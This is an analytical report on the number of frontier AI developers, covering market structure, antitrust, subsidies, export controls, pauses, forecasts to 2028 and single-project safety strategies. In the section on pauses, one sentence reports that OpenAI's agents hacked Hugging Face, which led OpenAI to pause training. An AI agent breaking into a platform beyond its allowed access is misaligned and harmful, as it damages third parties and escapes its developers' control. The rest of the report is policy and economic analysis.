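Costs, chips, copying and revenue explain much of the present count. The strongest claim about this market structure is that it fixes the number of leading developers and nobody can change it. On that view, if Anthropic closed tomorrow, another company would grow into its place, and there would soon be as many leading developers as before. A more modest claim is that structure only sets a range. The market might have room for two to four leading developers, and laws, subsidies and founders' decisions would determine how many there are. The weakest claim is that people can change the structure itself, by changing what it costs to enter, how much customers spend or how easily followers copy.

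Frontier AI is too new for these claims to have been properly tested, but governments have tried to change the number of firms in older industries with very high fixed costs.

### Passenger aircraft and advanced chips

In 1970 Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed dominated the market for large passenger jets outside the Soviet bloc. That December, France and West Germany set up Airbus. European governments lent it much of the cost of developing each new model, and it repaid them out of sales. American trade officials later put this subsidised financing at $18 billion. Airbus's first aircraft entered service in 1974, but the company didn't overtake Boeing in annual deliveries until 2003.

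By then Lockheed had stopped making airliners and Boeing had absorbed McDonnell Douglas. Without Airbus, the market would probably have ended up with one large manufacturer instead of two. But the subsidies didn't keep four companies in business, and competition from Airbus may have hastened the American exits. This fits the claim about a range. China has been trying to add another manufacturer since 2008, and its C919, which has Western engines, first carried paying passengers in 2023.

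About two dozen companies could produce the most advanced chips in the early 2000s. Now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete at the leading edge, where a new factory costs around $20 billion. The United States set aside $39 billion for chip factories in 2022 and took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025. This support may have helped keep the number of companies at three, but it hasn't raised it.

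In 1987, Taiwan's government put up nearly half the capital for TSMC, which makes chips only to other companies' designs. Companies such as Nvidia could then sell advanced chips without paying for a factory. The number of companies designing chips grew even as the number of leading manufacturers shrank. The government's investment changed the industry's structure, although someone else might have built a similar company a few years later.

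Copying the Airbus approach in AI would be expensive. OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 is nearly three times the financing that American officials said Airbus received over several decades (without adjusting for inflation). Airbus also took 33 years to catch up, and a government couldn't wait that long for its AI developer to do the same.

### Merger control and the antimonopoly dispute

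Merger control can stop the number from falling when one developer tries to buy another. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Chinese officials forced the companies to reverse the deal after a security review, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). But a company can get much of what it wants from another developer without buying it, as Microsoft did when it hired most of Inflection's staff. Blocking a purchase also doesn't help a developer that can't survive alone. Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commission member, said in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that companies shut out of a market can only sell themselves to the incumbent or go out of business.

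Narechania and another legal scholar, Ganesh Sitaraman, want governments to go much further. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, their 2024 article, draws on the law of networks, platforms and utilities. According to Goldstein and Salib's summary of the antimonopoly case, governments should consider regulating AI companies' prices and products, financing competitors or public alternatives, and requiring democratic governance. They should also start now, because waiting would ignore existing harm and leave regulators facing more powerful companies later.

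Goldstein and Salib recommend doing "nothing, at least for now" about market power in AI. They argue that monopoly is harmful because it raises prices and lowers quality, but that some market power also pays for innovation, which is why governments grant patents. They think regulation could leave customers worse off in the long run, because AI companies are competing fiercely and improving their products quickly, and that price and quality controls would do the most damage. They also cite a textbook's warning that regulation often outlives the monopoly it was meant for. The textbook's example of a monopoly that faded is American railroads, which faced competition from trucks from the 1920s on.

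The antimonopoly remedies would change the number of developers in opposite directions. In the entry model with a given fixed cost, a price cap that cut developers' earnings after marginal costs by a fifth would reduce the number of developers by about 11%, enough to go from five to four. Publicly financing a competitor would add one, at least while the money lasted. Anyone who wants more developers should therefore oppose the price cap.

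The leading company has changed several times, which supports Goldstein and Salib's view that the market is competitive. Anthropic's margins are harder to reconcile with that view, unless the chip shortage explains them. Goldstein and Salib also leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, although the case for intervention is probably stronger there. Delaying intervention does little harm while newcomers can still reach the frontier. But a merger between leaders would be hard to undo, so it makes sense for governments to police mergers even if they do nothing else.

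Vipra and Korinek take a position in between. They want regulators to keep the market open to newcomers, but also to prepare to treat the leading developers like public utilities, with rules on price, quality and equal access. These rules would be meant to limit the harm if there are only a few developers. They also see a possible benefit in concentration, because a developer under less competitive pressure may release products less hastily and spend more on safety.

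### Public money and computing power

Public computing power lowers the fixed cost of entry. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and UC Berkeley proposed shared access to AI infrastructure in a paper described in PYMNTS's *Experts Expect Limited Competition in Generative AI Industry*. They expected incumbents' control of computing power, data and other assets to keep newcomers out for a long time, but didn't expect secrecy and patents to do so.

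Whether subsidies add developers depends on who gets them. In the entry model with customer spending of $100 billion and a fixed cost of $4 billion, a government that paid half of every developer's fixed cost would raise the number of developers from five to seven. In Sutton's model, where firms choose how much to spend on quality, the same subsidy adds no developers. Each firm spends twice as much because its rivals get the discount too. A government that wants another frontier developer has to support a particular one that would otherwise drop out, and even then that developer may displace another.

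Matching Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure would cost nearly $10 billion a quarter. Supporting a follower costs much less. The United Arab Emirates backs the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI. David Bellamy, a research scientist there, told NPR that the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If that estimate is right, public money has already added a developer at about the six-month cut-off.

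### Chip export controls

American export controls reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies that trail the leading AI developers. The US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022 and stopped Chinese companies from ordering through overseas affiliates in 2023. AFP's *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that many then rented chips in South-East Asia.

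On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this as well. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk expects China's frontier computing power to fall a little over a month further behind schedule by the end of 2028 for every tenth of the rented computing power that the rule stops.

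It is uncertain how much the rule will stop. It exempts chips that only run commercial recommendation systems, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is probably the largest customer of the company that owns the two biggest sites in Malaysia. Many restricted chips got past earlier controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total capacity of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China, equal to about four fifths of OpenAI's total data-centre capacity at the end of 2025.

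Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares strict enforcement with a transactional American policy that would let Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud companies. In 2027, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would be 12 under strict enforcement and 6 under the transactional policy. The table gives the ratio in 2030.

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
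|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

The earlier formula for the capability lag, ln R / ln G, converts these ratios into months. With effective compute growing 8.5-fold a year, doubling the ratio in 2027 adds about four months to the Chinese lag. In 2030 strict enforcement adds about seven months if Chinese chipmaking struggles but only three if it succeeds. The calculation assumes that the gap between leading developers changes in proportion to the gap between the countries. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* similarly reports that the lag could grow to about nine months, from three to six. American companies are making their models harder to distil, which would account for part of that increase.

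Six developers were within six months of the leader in the August data. If the Chinese developers fell another four months behind, four developers would remain within that range, all of them American. The leading group would still have three members.

US chip controls might also force some followers to close. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stocks of Nvidia chips, priority access to the best Chinese ones and income from other businesses. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. If the controls work, they may leave China with fewer developers, mostly inside large conglomerates.

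### China's draft rules and open weights

China's government has proposed its own export controls, in a draft of 16 October 2026 that covers 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTalk, a developer would need a licence to export the weights or core methods of a large model that meets any of three conditions: at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on one of several measures. No released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by October, but four had reached 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which would apply only if the developer had also trained the model on "important data", such as data whose leak could endanger national security.

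The draft mainly affects how capability spreads to followers outside China. Companies that build on Chinese weights, as Cursor did with Moonshot's, could lose the models they start from. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes similar uncertainty for Indian businesses. But the draft exempts weights that are already public, promises simpler licensing for open-source exports and does not restrict access through websites and programming interfaces. Much depends on how officials use it, since they could approve nearly everything or push Chinese developers towards selling access instead of giving models away.

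The draft would also require a licence before a foreign company could take control of covered Chinese technology, even if the start-up with the technology had moved abroad. That would make it harder for an American developer to buy a Chinese rival.

Companies can release model weights without any government's involvement, and doing so changes both followers' costs and leaders' revenue. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a September survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of business token use, up from 23% a year earlier. Open-weight models must have a smaller share of revenue, since they are cheaper. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, the leaders might keep more customers, while would-be followers elsewhere would have to pay for more of their own training.

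### Safety duties and nationalisation

Safety rules usually add a fixed cost. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside each frontier company. If compliance cost $100 million a year, a developer with fixed costs of $4 billion would see them rise by 2.5%, and the entry formula implies about 1% fewer developers. The same $100 million could equal nearly half of what Z.ai or MiniMax spent on research and training compute in a year. Exempting smaller developers would avoid this problem, but it would also exempt some models that are only months behind the frontier.

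A government that can refuse permission to train or release a model has more direct power over the number, since it could license three developers or only one. Nationalisation goes furthest. As a precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on nuclear materials and the plants that made them, and private companies could own reactors only after Congress changed the law in 1954. But the monopoly applied only within the US, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952.

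If the United States merged its five main AI developers, the number of developers within seven months of the leader would fall from nine to five, leaving the merged project and four Chinese companies. It might then fall further, because the five American companies together had about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. If the merged project could use all of it as efficiently, the lag formula implies that followers would fall about seven months further behind. But a merger on that scale could easily waste some of this advantage, as Google's and Meta's troubles suggest.

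### Who gains from a pause

By September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Microsoft had all said they supported slowing AI development in some form. Smaller companies objected that this would protect the leaders. Bellamy told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, warned that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of companies that already had the most computing power, capital and customers. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow down.

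President Trump and others argue the opposite, that a slowdown by American companies would let Chinese companies overtake them. Both arguments can be right, because they are about different kinds of pause.

| Who slows down | Effect on the gap | Likely effect on the number |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | Other leaders move ahead of it | One fewer leader if the pause is long |
| All the leaders, but not the followers | Followers catch up | More developers at the front |
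| Everyone stops training | The gap stays the same | Fewer followers, if investors give up on them |
| Nobody may exceed a set capability | Followers catch up to the limit | More developers at the limit |

In the second case, followers might approach the leaders quickly but take longer to pass them. Followers have relied partly on the leaders' outputs and discoveries, and would have fewer new ones to copy. In the last case, falling training costs would keep bringing more developers up to the limit. A capability limit therefore entrenches the leaders much less than a freeze on training does.

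Anthropic has tried a short pause on its own. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions). Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

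The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

That estimate is about when dangerous AI arrives, not Anthropic's position relative to its rivals. At 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, less than the uncertainty in a single score. A follower eight points behind would close about a fifth of the gap if Anthropic made no progress for that long. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI also paused training, for two weeks, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI still released GPT-6 in September and won back many business customers. Pauses this short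 don't seem to change the number of leaders.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try 14 days. The table combines Lifland's median estimates with those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). All the estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.

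| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

While they wait, developers can keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. These delays are all much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hoped to gain from slowing down. A waiting period could still affect the number of developers. If automated research makes leads grow, forcing every leader to wait before using its best model would weaken that feedback and give the others more time. A rule that applied only to American companies would give some of that time to Chinese developers.

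### Founding decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic were founded partly for reasons other than profit. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015. Dario Amodei, who led its GPT-3 project, left and helped found Anthropic in 2021, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Amodei says Anthropic's aim was to show that careful development could succeed, so that competition for staff and customers would push other companies to copy it.

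Neither company had an obvious opening. Goldstein and Salib point out that in 2017 Google looked like the natural monopolist, because it had just invented the transformer and had plenty of money and computing power. But Google had published the invention, and investors were willing to back challengers. Without those two conditions, the founders would have achieved little, whatever their intentions.

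Other researchers left to found companies under the same conditions, so some new companies would very likely have entered the field whoever the founders were. But none of these researchers' companies has led the field, which suggests that successful founders are harder to replace than unsuccessful ones. One of the companies might have done so if OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't attracted so much of the money and talent.

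Without Anthropic, the leading group in December 2026 would probably have two members, unless Amazon and Google had backed an equally good team with money and chips. Removing OpenAI would change more, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and Google would have had less reason to hurry. The race might have started later, with Google well ahead.

Over a decade or more, investors would probably fund another frontier developer if it could be profitable, and xAI's early rise suggests that this can happen much faster. So a decision about whether to found a company may change the number of leading developers for only a few years. That could be long enough to matter if automated research turns an early lead into a lasting one.

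## Forecasting the number of frontier developers

Founders, investors and governments can change the number of frontier developers within a few years, so a forecast far beyond 2028 would be mostly guesswork. Even a short-term forecast needs a stated cut-off for how far behind the leader a frontier developer can be. In the August 2026 data, moving the cut-off from six months to seven raised the count from six to nine. Someone who predicts "about seven developers" without giving a cut-off could claim to be right in either case.

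### From total compute to a number of models

In April 2025 two researchers forecast how many AI models would pass certain levels of training compute by the end of 2028. They started with total computing power for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year, or 280-fold in four years. They split this between training and other uses, such as serving customers, and then divided the training share among models of different sizes.

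The "largest model share" is the fraction of a year's training compute that goes into the single largest model. If the share is 50%, there is only enough compute for two models of that size, so at most two developers can train one. If the share is 5%, up to twenty can. The real number will be lower than this limit because smaller models use some of the compute.

| What the forecast counts | Median | 90% interval |
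|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run | 14–16 | 6–35 |

The first two rows use fixed thresholds, which more developers can afford to reach each year as chips get cheaper. The third row's threshold rises with the largest training run, so that row's median stays about the same from year to year.

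A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar forecast from different inputs. It projects about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028, and a median of 11 models in 2030 with training compute near that of the largest run. The 2030 figure ranges from three models if only one or two developers keep paying for the largest runs to 56 if investment booms and spreads widely. In the median scenario, the largest run uses about 20% of all training compute, which leaves room for at most five developers at that scale.

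### Why models outnumber developers

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from only 12 developers. OpenAI had trained eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. The 12 also include the oil company Aramco, which has never been near the frontier, and Inflection AI, which was no longer independent by then.

If each developer trains two or three models near the largest scale a year, the April forecast of 14 to 16 such models implies five to eight developers. The full interval of 6 to 35 models implies two to about 18 developers.

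Compute thresholds can also misclassify developers. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A model within a factor of ten of the largest run may therefore use only as much compute as the largest run did 17 months earlier. But a count of models above 10^26 FLOP would have missed Moonshot and Alibaba, which were within six months of the leader in capability, because no Chinese model released by October 2026 had used that much compute.

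### Whether more developers reached the largest scale

The April forecast assumes that more developers will train at the largest scale over time. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't support this so far.

By one outside estimate, pretraining Anthropic's Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a reasonable guess is that it achieves 40% of that in training. At that speed, with all the chips they were using at the end of 2025, SpaceXAI could have trained such a model in about two months and OpenAI in three weeks. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta would have taken somewhere in between, so at least five developers had enough chips.

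Observers had already picked out the same five. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, had called them the "finalists" in the race, pairing OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. In June 2025 the blog post *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* found no other contender for frontier training compute in 2026. It estimated that a frontier training system cost $5–7 billion in 2024 and would cost $35–45 billion in 2026.

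The post was right about the group as a whole but less accurate about its individual members. It expressed confidence only about Google and OpenAI, and doubt about whether xAI could raise the money. SpaceXAI now has the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

A sixth developer at this scale may be most likely to come from China, but China is still far behind. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The data centre could train a 10^26 FLOP model in about a month but would need a year to match the estimated training compute of Mythos 5. Among the five American developers, the largest had about twice as much computing power as the smallest at the end of 2024 and nearly three times as much a year later.

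Developers with enough chips for a huge training run may also choose not to do one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that developers use a lot of compute on experiments, to be sure of a method before committing to a long and expensive run. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

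The April forecast could still be right about the number of models. Even with no new developers, five developers that each train three large models a year would produce 15.

### Forecasts for new entrants

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* covers six young companies with famous founders, most of which have raised at least $1 billion. It predicts when each will first have a frontier model, defined as one in the top five on a recognised index. A model from a company that releases nothing counts if credible reporting and expert assessment show that it is as good. The forecast ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

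| Company (founder) | First frontier model, median | Range | Power capacity at end of 2028, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | April 2031 | November 2027 – July 2039 | 0.29 GW |
| Reflection AI (Misha Laskin) | October 2031 | June 2028 – never | 0.12 GW |
| Thinking Machines (Mira Murati) | January 2032 | July 2028 – June 2041 | 0.9 GW |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | October 2036 | August 2029 – never | 0.16 GW |
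| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | January 2038 | June 2029 – never | 0.21 GW |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | June 2039 | September 2030 – never | 0.028 GW |

Even Thinking Machines, which has a deal with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of new systems, would have less than half as much capacity in 2028 as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion, roughly a fifth of what *Musings* estimated a 2026 training system would cost. Reflection rents its computing power from SpaceX for $150 million a month, and either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice.

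The models these companies have released are also far behind. In October 2026, FutureSearch gave Thinking Machines' best model 26 points on the Artificial Analysis index, while the top five scored 54 to 58. Reflection's first model scored 30.

Interpolating between FutureSearch's percentiles gives Safe Superintelligence about a 20% chance of a frontier model by the end of 2028, Thinking Machines and Reflection about 15% each, and the other three perhaps 5% each. On average, that adds about 0.65 developers. Requiring a top-five place is stricter than requiring a model to be within six months of the leader, because two or three companies can fill all five places. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, scored only 46, although open-weight models were about four months behind the leader on the ECI earlier in the year.

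### How earlier forecasts have turned out

In January 2026 FutureSearch predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of the year, with Google and OpenAI tied for second. With under four weeks left, that looks right, but some of the reasoning was wrong. FutureSearch ranked xAI second for computing power and Anthropic last, while Epoch AI has since estimated that Anthropic was using nearly twice as much as xAI. The leader also changed twice in the autumn, so if the forecast is correct, that will be partly because of the date it was made for.

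On the forecasting website Metaculus, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* Shortly before the question closed, the combined estimate of its 67 forecasters was six, with a range of 4.6 to 8.1. A count of the five American developers with the most computing power would fall within that range, although Metaculus uses its own definition of a frontier lab and Epoch's data leave out Chinese developers.

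Predicting which companies would join has been harder. The prediction market *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the frontier laboratories of April 2023. It names Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face among the companies expected to qualify with about ten times as much training compute. Of those four, only Meta was within six months of the leader in August 2026. The list didn't include xAI, Alibaba or Moonshot.

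Forecasters did better on whether a frontier laboratory would appear in a country that isn't a democracy. They gave this an 85% chance on PeterWildeford's (2023) question, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?*, which Metaculus resolved as "yes" that September.

Whether another prediction about China came true depends on the standard applied. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese developer would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts the prediction as correct because Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first in a web development ranking. But State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* had said that a win on a narrow task would not count, and by that standard the prediction failed.

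Several relevant questions are still open:

- **New leading laboratories.** Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) asks how many will get there within two years of their founding. In November 2025 forecasters thought two or three was the most likely answer. By June 2026, Metaculus showed a 50% chance of none or one, 33% for two or three and 12% for four or five.
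- **A newcomer in the top two.** In April 2025, traders put the answer to *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* at 90%. "New" here means outside a list of established companies, so DeepSeek or Moonshot would count. None has managed it, and 90% now looks far too high. DeepSeek's R1 was three months old at the time, which may have made traders too optimistic.
- **A merger.** In October 2025 traders gave a 47% chance that two of the top laboratories would merge by the end of 2027. None of the leading three has merged with another so far.

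### A worked forecast for the end of 2028

This example predicts how many separately controlled developers will be within six months of the leader on 31 December 2028. It measures the lag on the ECI, as in the census, but counts only models released during 2028, to exclude developers that have stopped competing. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, so a formal forecast should also state which version it uses.

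The inputs are assumptions, based on a short record:

- **Starting count: six.** These are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta. The example assumes that the August count still holds.
- **Entry: one developer a year.** At least eight developers have been within about six months of the leader at some time since 2020. Besides the six, xAI's Grok 4 scored only slightly below OpenAI's month-old o3-pro in July 2025, in Epoch AI's data, and DeepSeek V3 roughly matched a six-month-old Claude model. If OpenAI was alone in mid-2020, seven others joined in about six years.
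- **Exit: 11% a year for each developer.** xAI (now SpaceXAI) and DeepSeek have since slipped just past the cut-off. The eight developers have spent roughly 18 years in the group between them, and 2/18 is 11%.

Whoever leads is in the group by definition, so only five of the six places are at risk. Each of those five developers has a 79% chance (0.89²) of still being there after two years, so about 4.0 remain. New entrants add about 1.8, after allowing for some that join and drop out again. The expected number is

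1 + 4.0 + 1.8 = 6.8.

The first row of the table shows the result when entries and exits happen at random around these rates. The other rows show the results for different rates, which represent different conditions.

| Assumed conditions | Entries a year | Exit rate a year | Median | 10th–90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates as since 2020 | 1 | 11% | 7 | 5–9 |
| Entry is harder and followers struggle | 0.5 | 20% | 5 | 3–7 |
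| Automated research widens the gaps | 0.25 | 35% | 3 | 2–5 |
| Investment bust, and followers lose funding | 0.5 | 30% | 4 | 2–6 |
| Investment bust, and leaders slow down most | 1 | 20% | 6 | 4–8 |

The second row seems more realistic than the first. A frontier training system costs several times what it did in 2024, the new American chip rule makes it harder for Chinese developers to keep up, and leaders may keep their best models to themselves. But SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai are all within about a month of the cut-off, and one good release could put any of them back at the frontier. Five or six developers is a reasonable single guess, and anything from three to eight would be unsurprising.

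The model treats each exit as independent, which makes its ranges too narrow. Chip controls, for example, could push out Moonshot and Alibaba together. The problem is worse for automated research, where the third row gives only about a 5% chance that a single developer is left. If one company's research pulled far ahead, all its rivals would drop out at nearly the same time, so the true chance of a single developer in that scenario is higher than the row shows. Automation could also increase the leader's advantage while rivals stay less than six months behind, which wouldn't change this count.

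### What to watch

The thresholds in the last two columns are judgements. Seven points on the ECI is about half a year of progress at the recent pace.

| Observation | Latest value | Towards one developer | Towards many |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI gap between the top two developers | 2 points in September 2026, roughly level in November | Over 7 points through two rounds of releases | Four or more developers within 2 points |
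| Computing power of the fifth-largest developer, relative to the largest | About 35% at the end of 2025 | Under 10% | A sixth developer above 33% |
| Open-weight lag on the ECI | 4 months in early 2026 | Over a year | Under 3 months |
| Best index score from the six new companies | 30, against 54 for fifth place | Leaders buy the strongest of them | One reaches the top five |
| Horinger's capacity relative to the largest data centre | 7% | No Chinese site above 10% | A Chinese site above 33% |
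| Unreleased models | OpenAI and Anthropic both have stronger ones | One leader routinely holds models back for over six months | Leaders sell new models within weeks |
| Money for OpenAI | Still trying to complete a $20 billion round | OpenAI merges with another leader | OpenAI and a newcomer both raise enough for the next generation |

The Epoch AI scores used for the first row show why one release isn't enough evidence. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points lower in software engineering.

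Computing power is the earliest indicator of how many developers will be at the frontier. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a developer that wants to own one by the end of 2028 has to start by about the end of 2026. Test scores come later, and they don't cover models that leading developers keep private unless outside evaluators such as METR have access and can publish their findings.

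## Strategies that rely on a single developer

Some well-known plans for making AI safe work only if one project has a clear lead or is the only one. In one plan, the leading company uses its lead to spend time on safety. In another, a government merges its country's developers into a single project. In a third, several countries run one project together. The best guess for the end of 2028 is five or six developers within six months of the leader, which would be too many for these plans to work.

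In each version, being ahead gives the leading developer time to fix a dangerous model, provided that copying takes longer than the pause. The table shows the other requirements.

| | Leading company | National project | International project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has to be ahead of | Every other developer | Foreign developers | Developers outside the member countries |
| Lead in 2026 | About zero: OpenAI and Anthropic are level | About four months over Moonshot, the nearest Chinese developer | The same, if the US joins |
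| Chips | More than any rival has | Most of the country's chips, and working export controls | Members' chips and control of the supply chain |
| Model weights | Safe from rivals and spies | Safe from governments that try harder to steal them | Also safe from seizure by a member |

### Spending a lead on safety

Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and stops improving its models for three months to work on safety. If the rival continues at its usual pace, the leader restarts with a one-month lead. But if the true lead was only two months, the rival will be a month ahead, and the most capable model will belong to a developer that didn't pause.

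A leader can't know its lead precisely. Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend about two months on either side of each developer's score. If the errors for the two developers are independent and normally distributed, a measured lead of four months carries the following risks.

| Months spent on safety | Measured lead left | Chance that the rival is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 5% |
| 2 | 2 months | 14% |
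| 3 | 1 month | 29% |
| 4 | none | 50% |

Unreleased models add to the uncertainty. A developer can also use up its lead gradually. If moving staff and chips to safety research slows its progress by a quarter, it loses three months of lead in a year.

No company has a lead like this now. The distribution of computing power doesn't suggest that one is coming either, since OpenAI had only about 10% more than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, which is worth about two weeks by the earlier lag formula. American companies are further ahead of Chinese companies than of each other, but one company can use that lead only if its American rivals slow down too.

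A developer that uses its lead to delay a release can lose that lead, as Anthropic may have done with Mythos. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article critical of the company, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. By September, OpenAI was ahead on the ECI. The delay may not have caused OpenAI's lead, because a company can keep using a model for research while withholding it from customers.

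The article also notes that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's more recent pause, because they didn't know when the next training run was due to start. Rivals have little reason to match a pause they can't confirm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that others can verify.

A lead could also help Anthropic get other companies to copy its safety practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company that is behind can still have some of this influence. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that rivals copy the race to superintelligence as well as the good practices. If a company in second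 place can also set an example, the argument about influencing other companies supports being a strong competitor more than being the only developer.

The value of a short lead also depends on how hard the safety problem is. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, which is far longer than the American lead over China and so would probably require an international agreement. A lead of a few months is enough for work that a developer already knows how to do, such as protecting its weights better, but it is unlikely to be enough if nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system.

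### One Western project

A government could create a longer lead by merging its developers. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask whether a government should do this. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the work people do. They define centralisation as merging all Western AGI projects or closing all but the leading one. Either would need heavy involvement from the US government. Strict licensing doesn't count as centralisation if more than one project still pretrains models.

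Centralisation would end racing between American companies, but Davidson and Hadshar think this might not help much. Teams inside one project could still race, and regulation could restrain racing between separate companies. Competition also has some benefits, because companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

Pooling computing power should lengthen the American lead over China, by about seven months on the earlier estimate, leaving more time to slow down later. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could offset some of that gain. A government that created the project to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, however far ahead it was.

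China's response could cancel the rest. It might merge its own developers, perhaps more quickly than the United States, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Its reaction to a milder proposal makes this worry more credible. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the state newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

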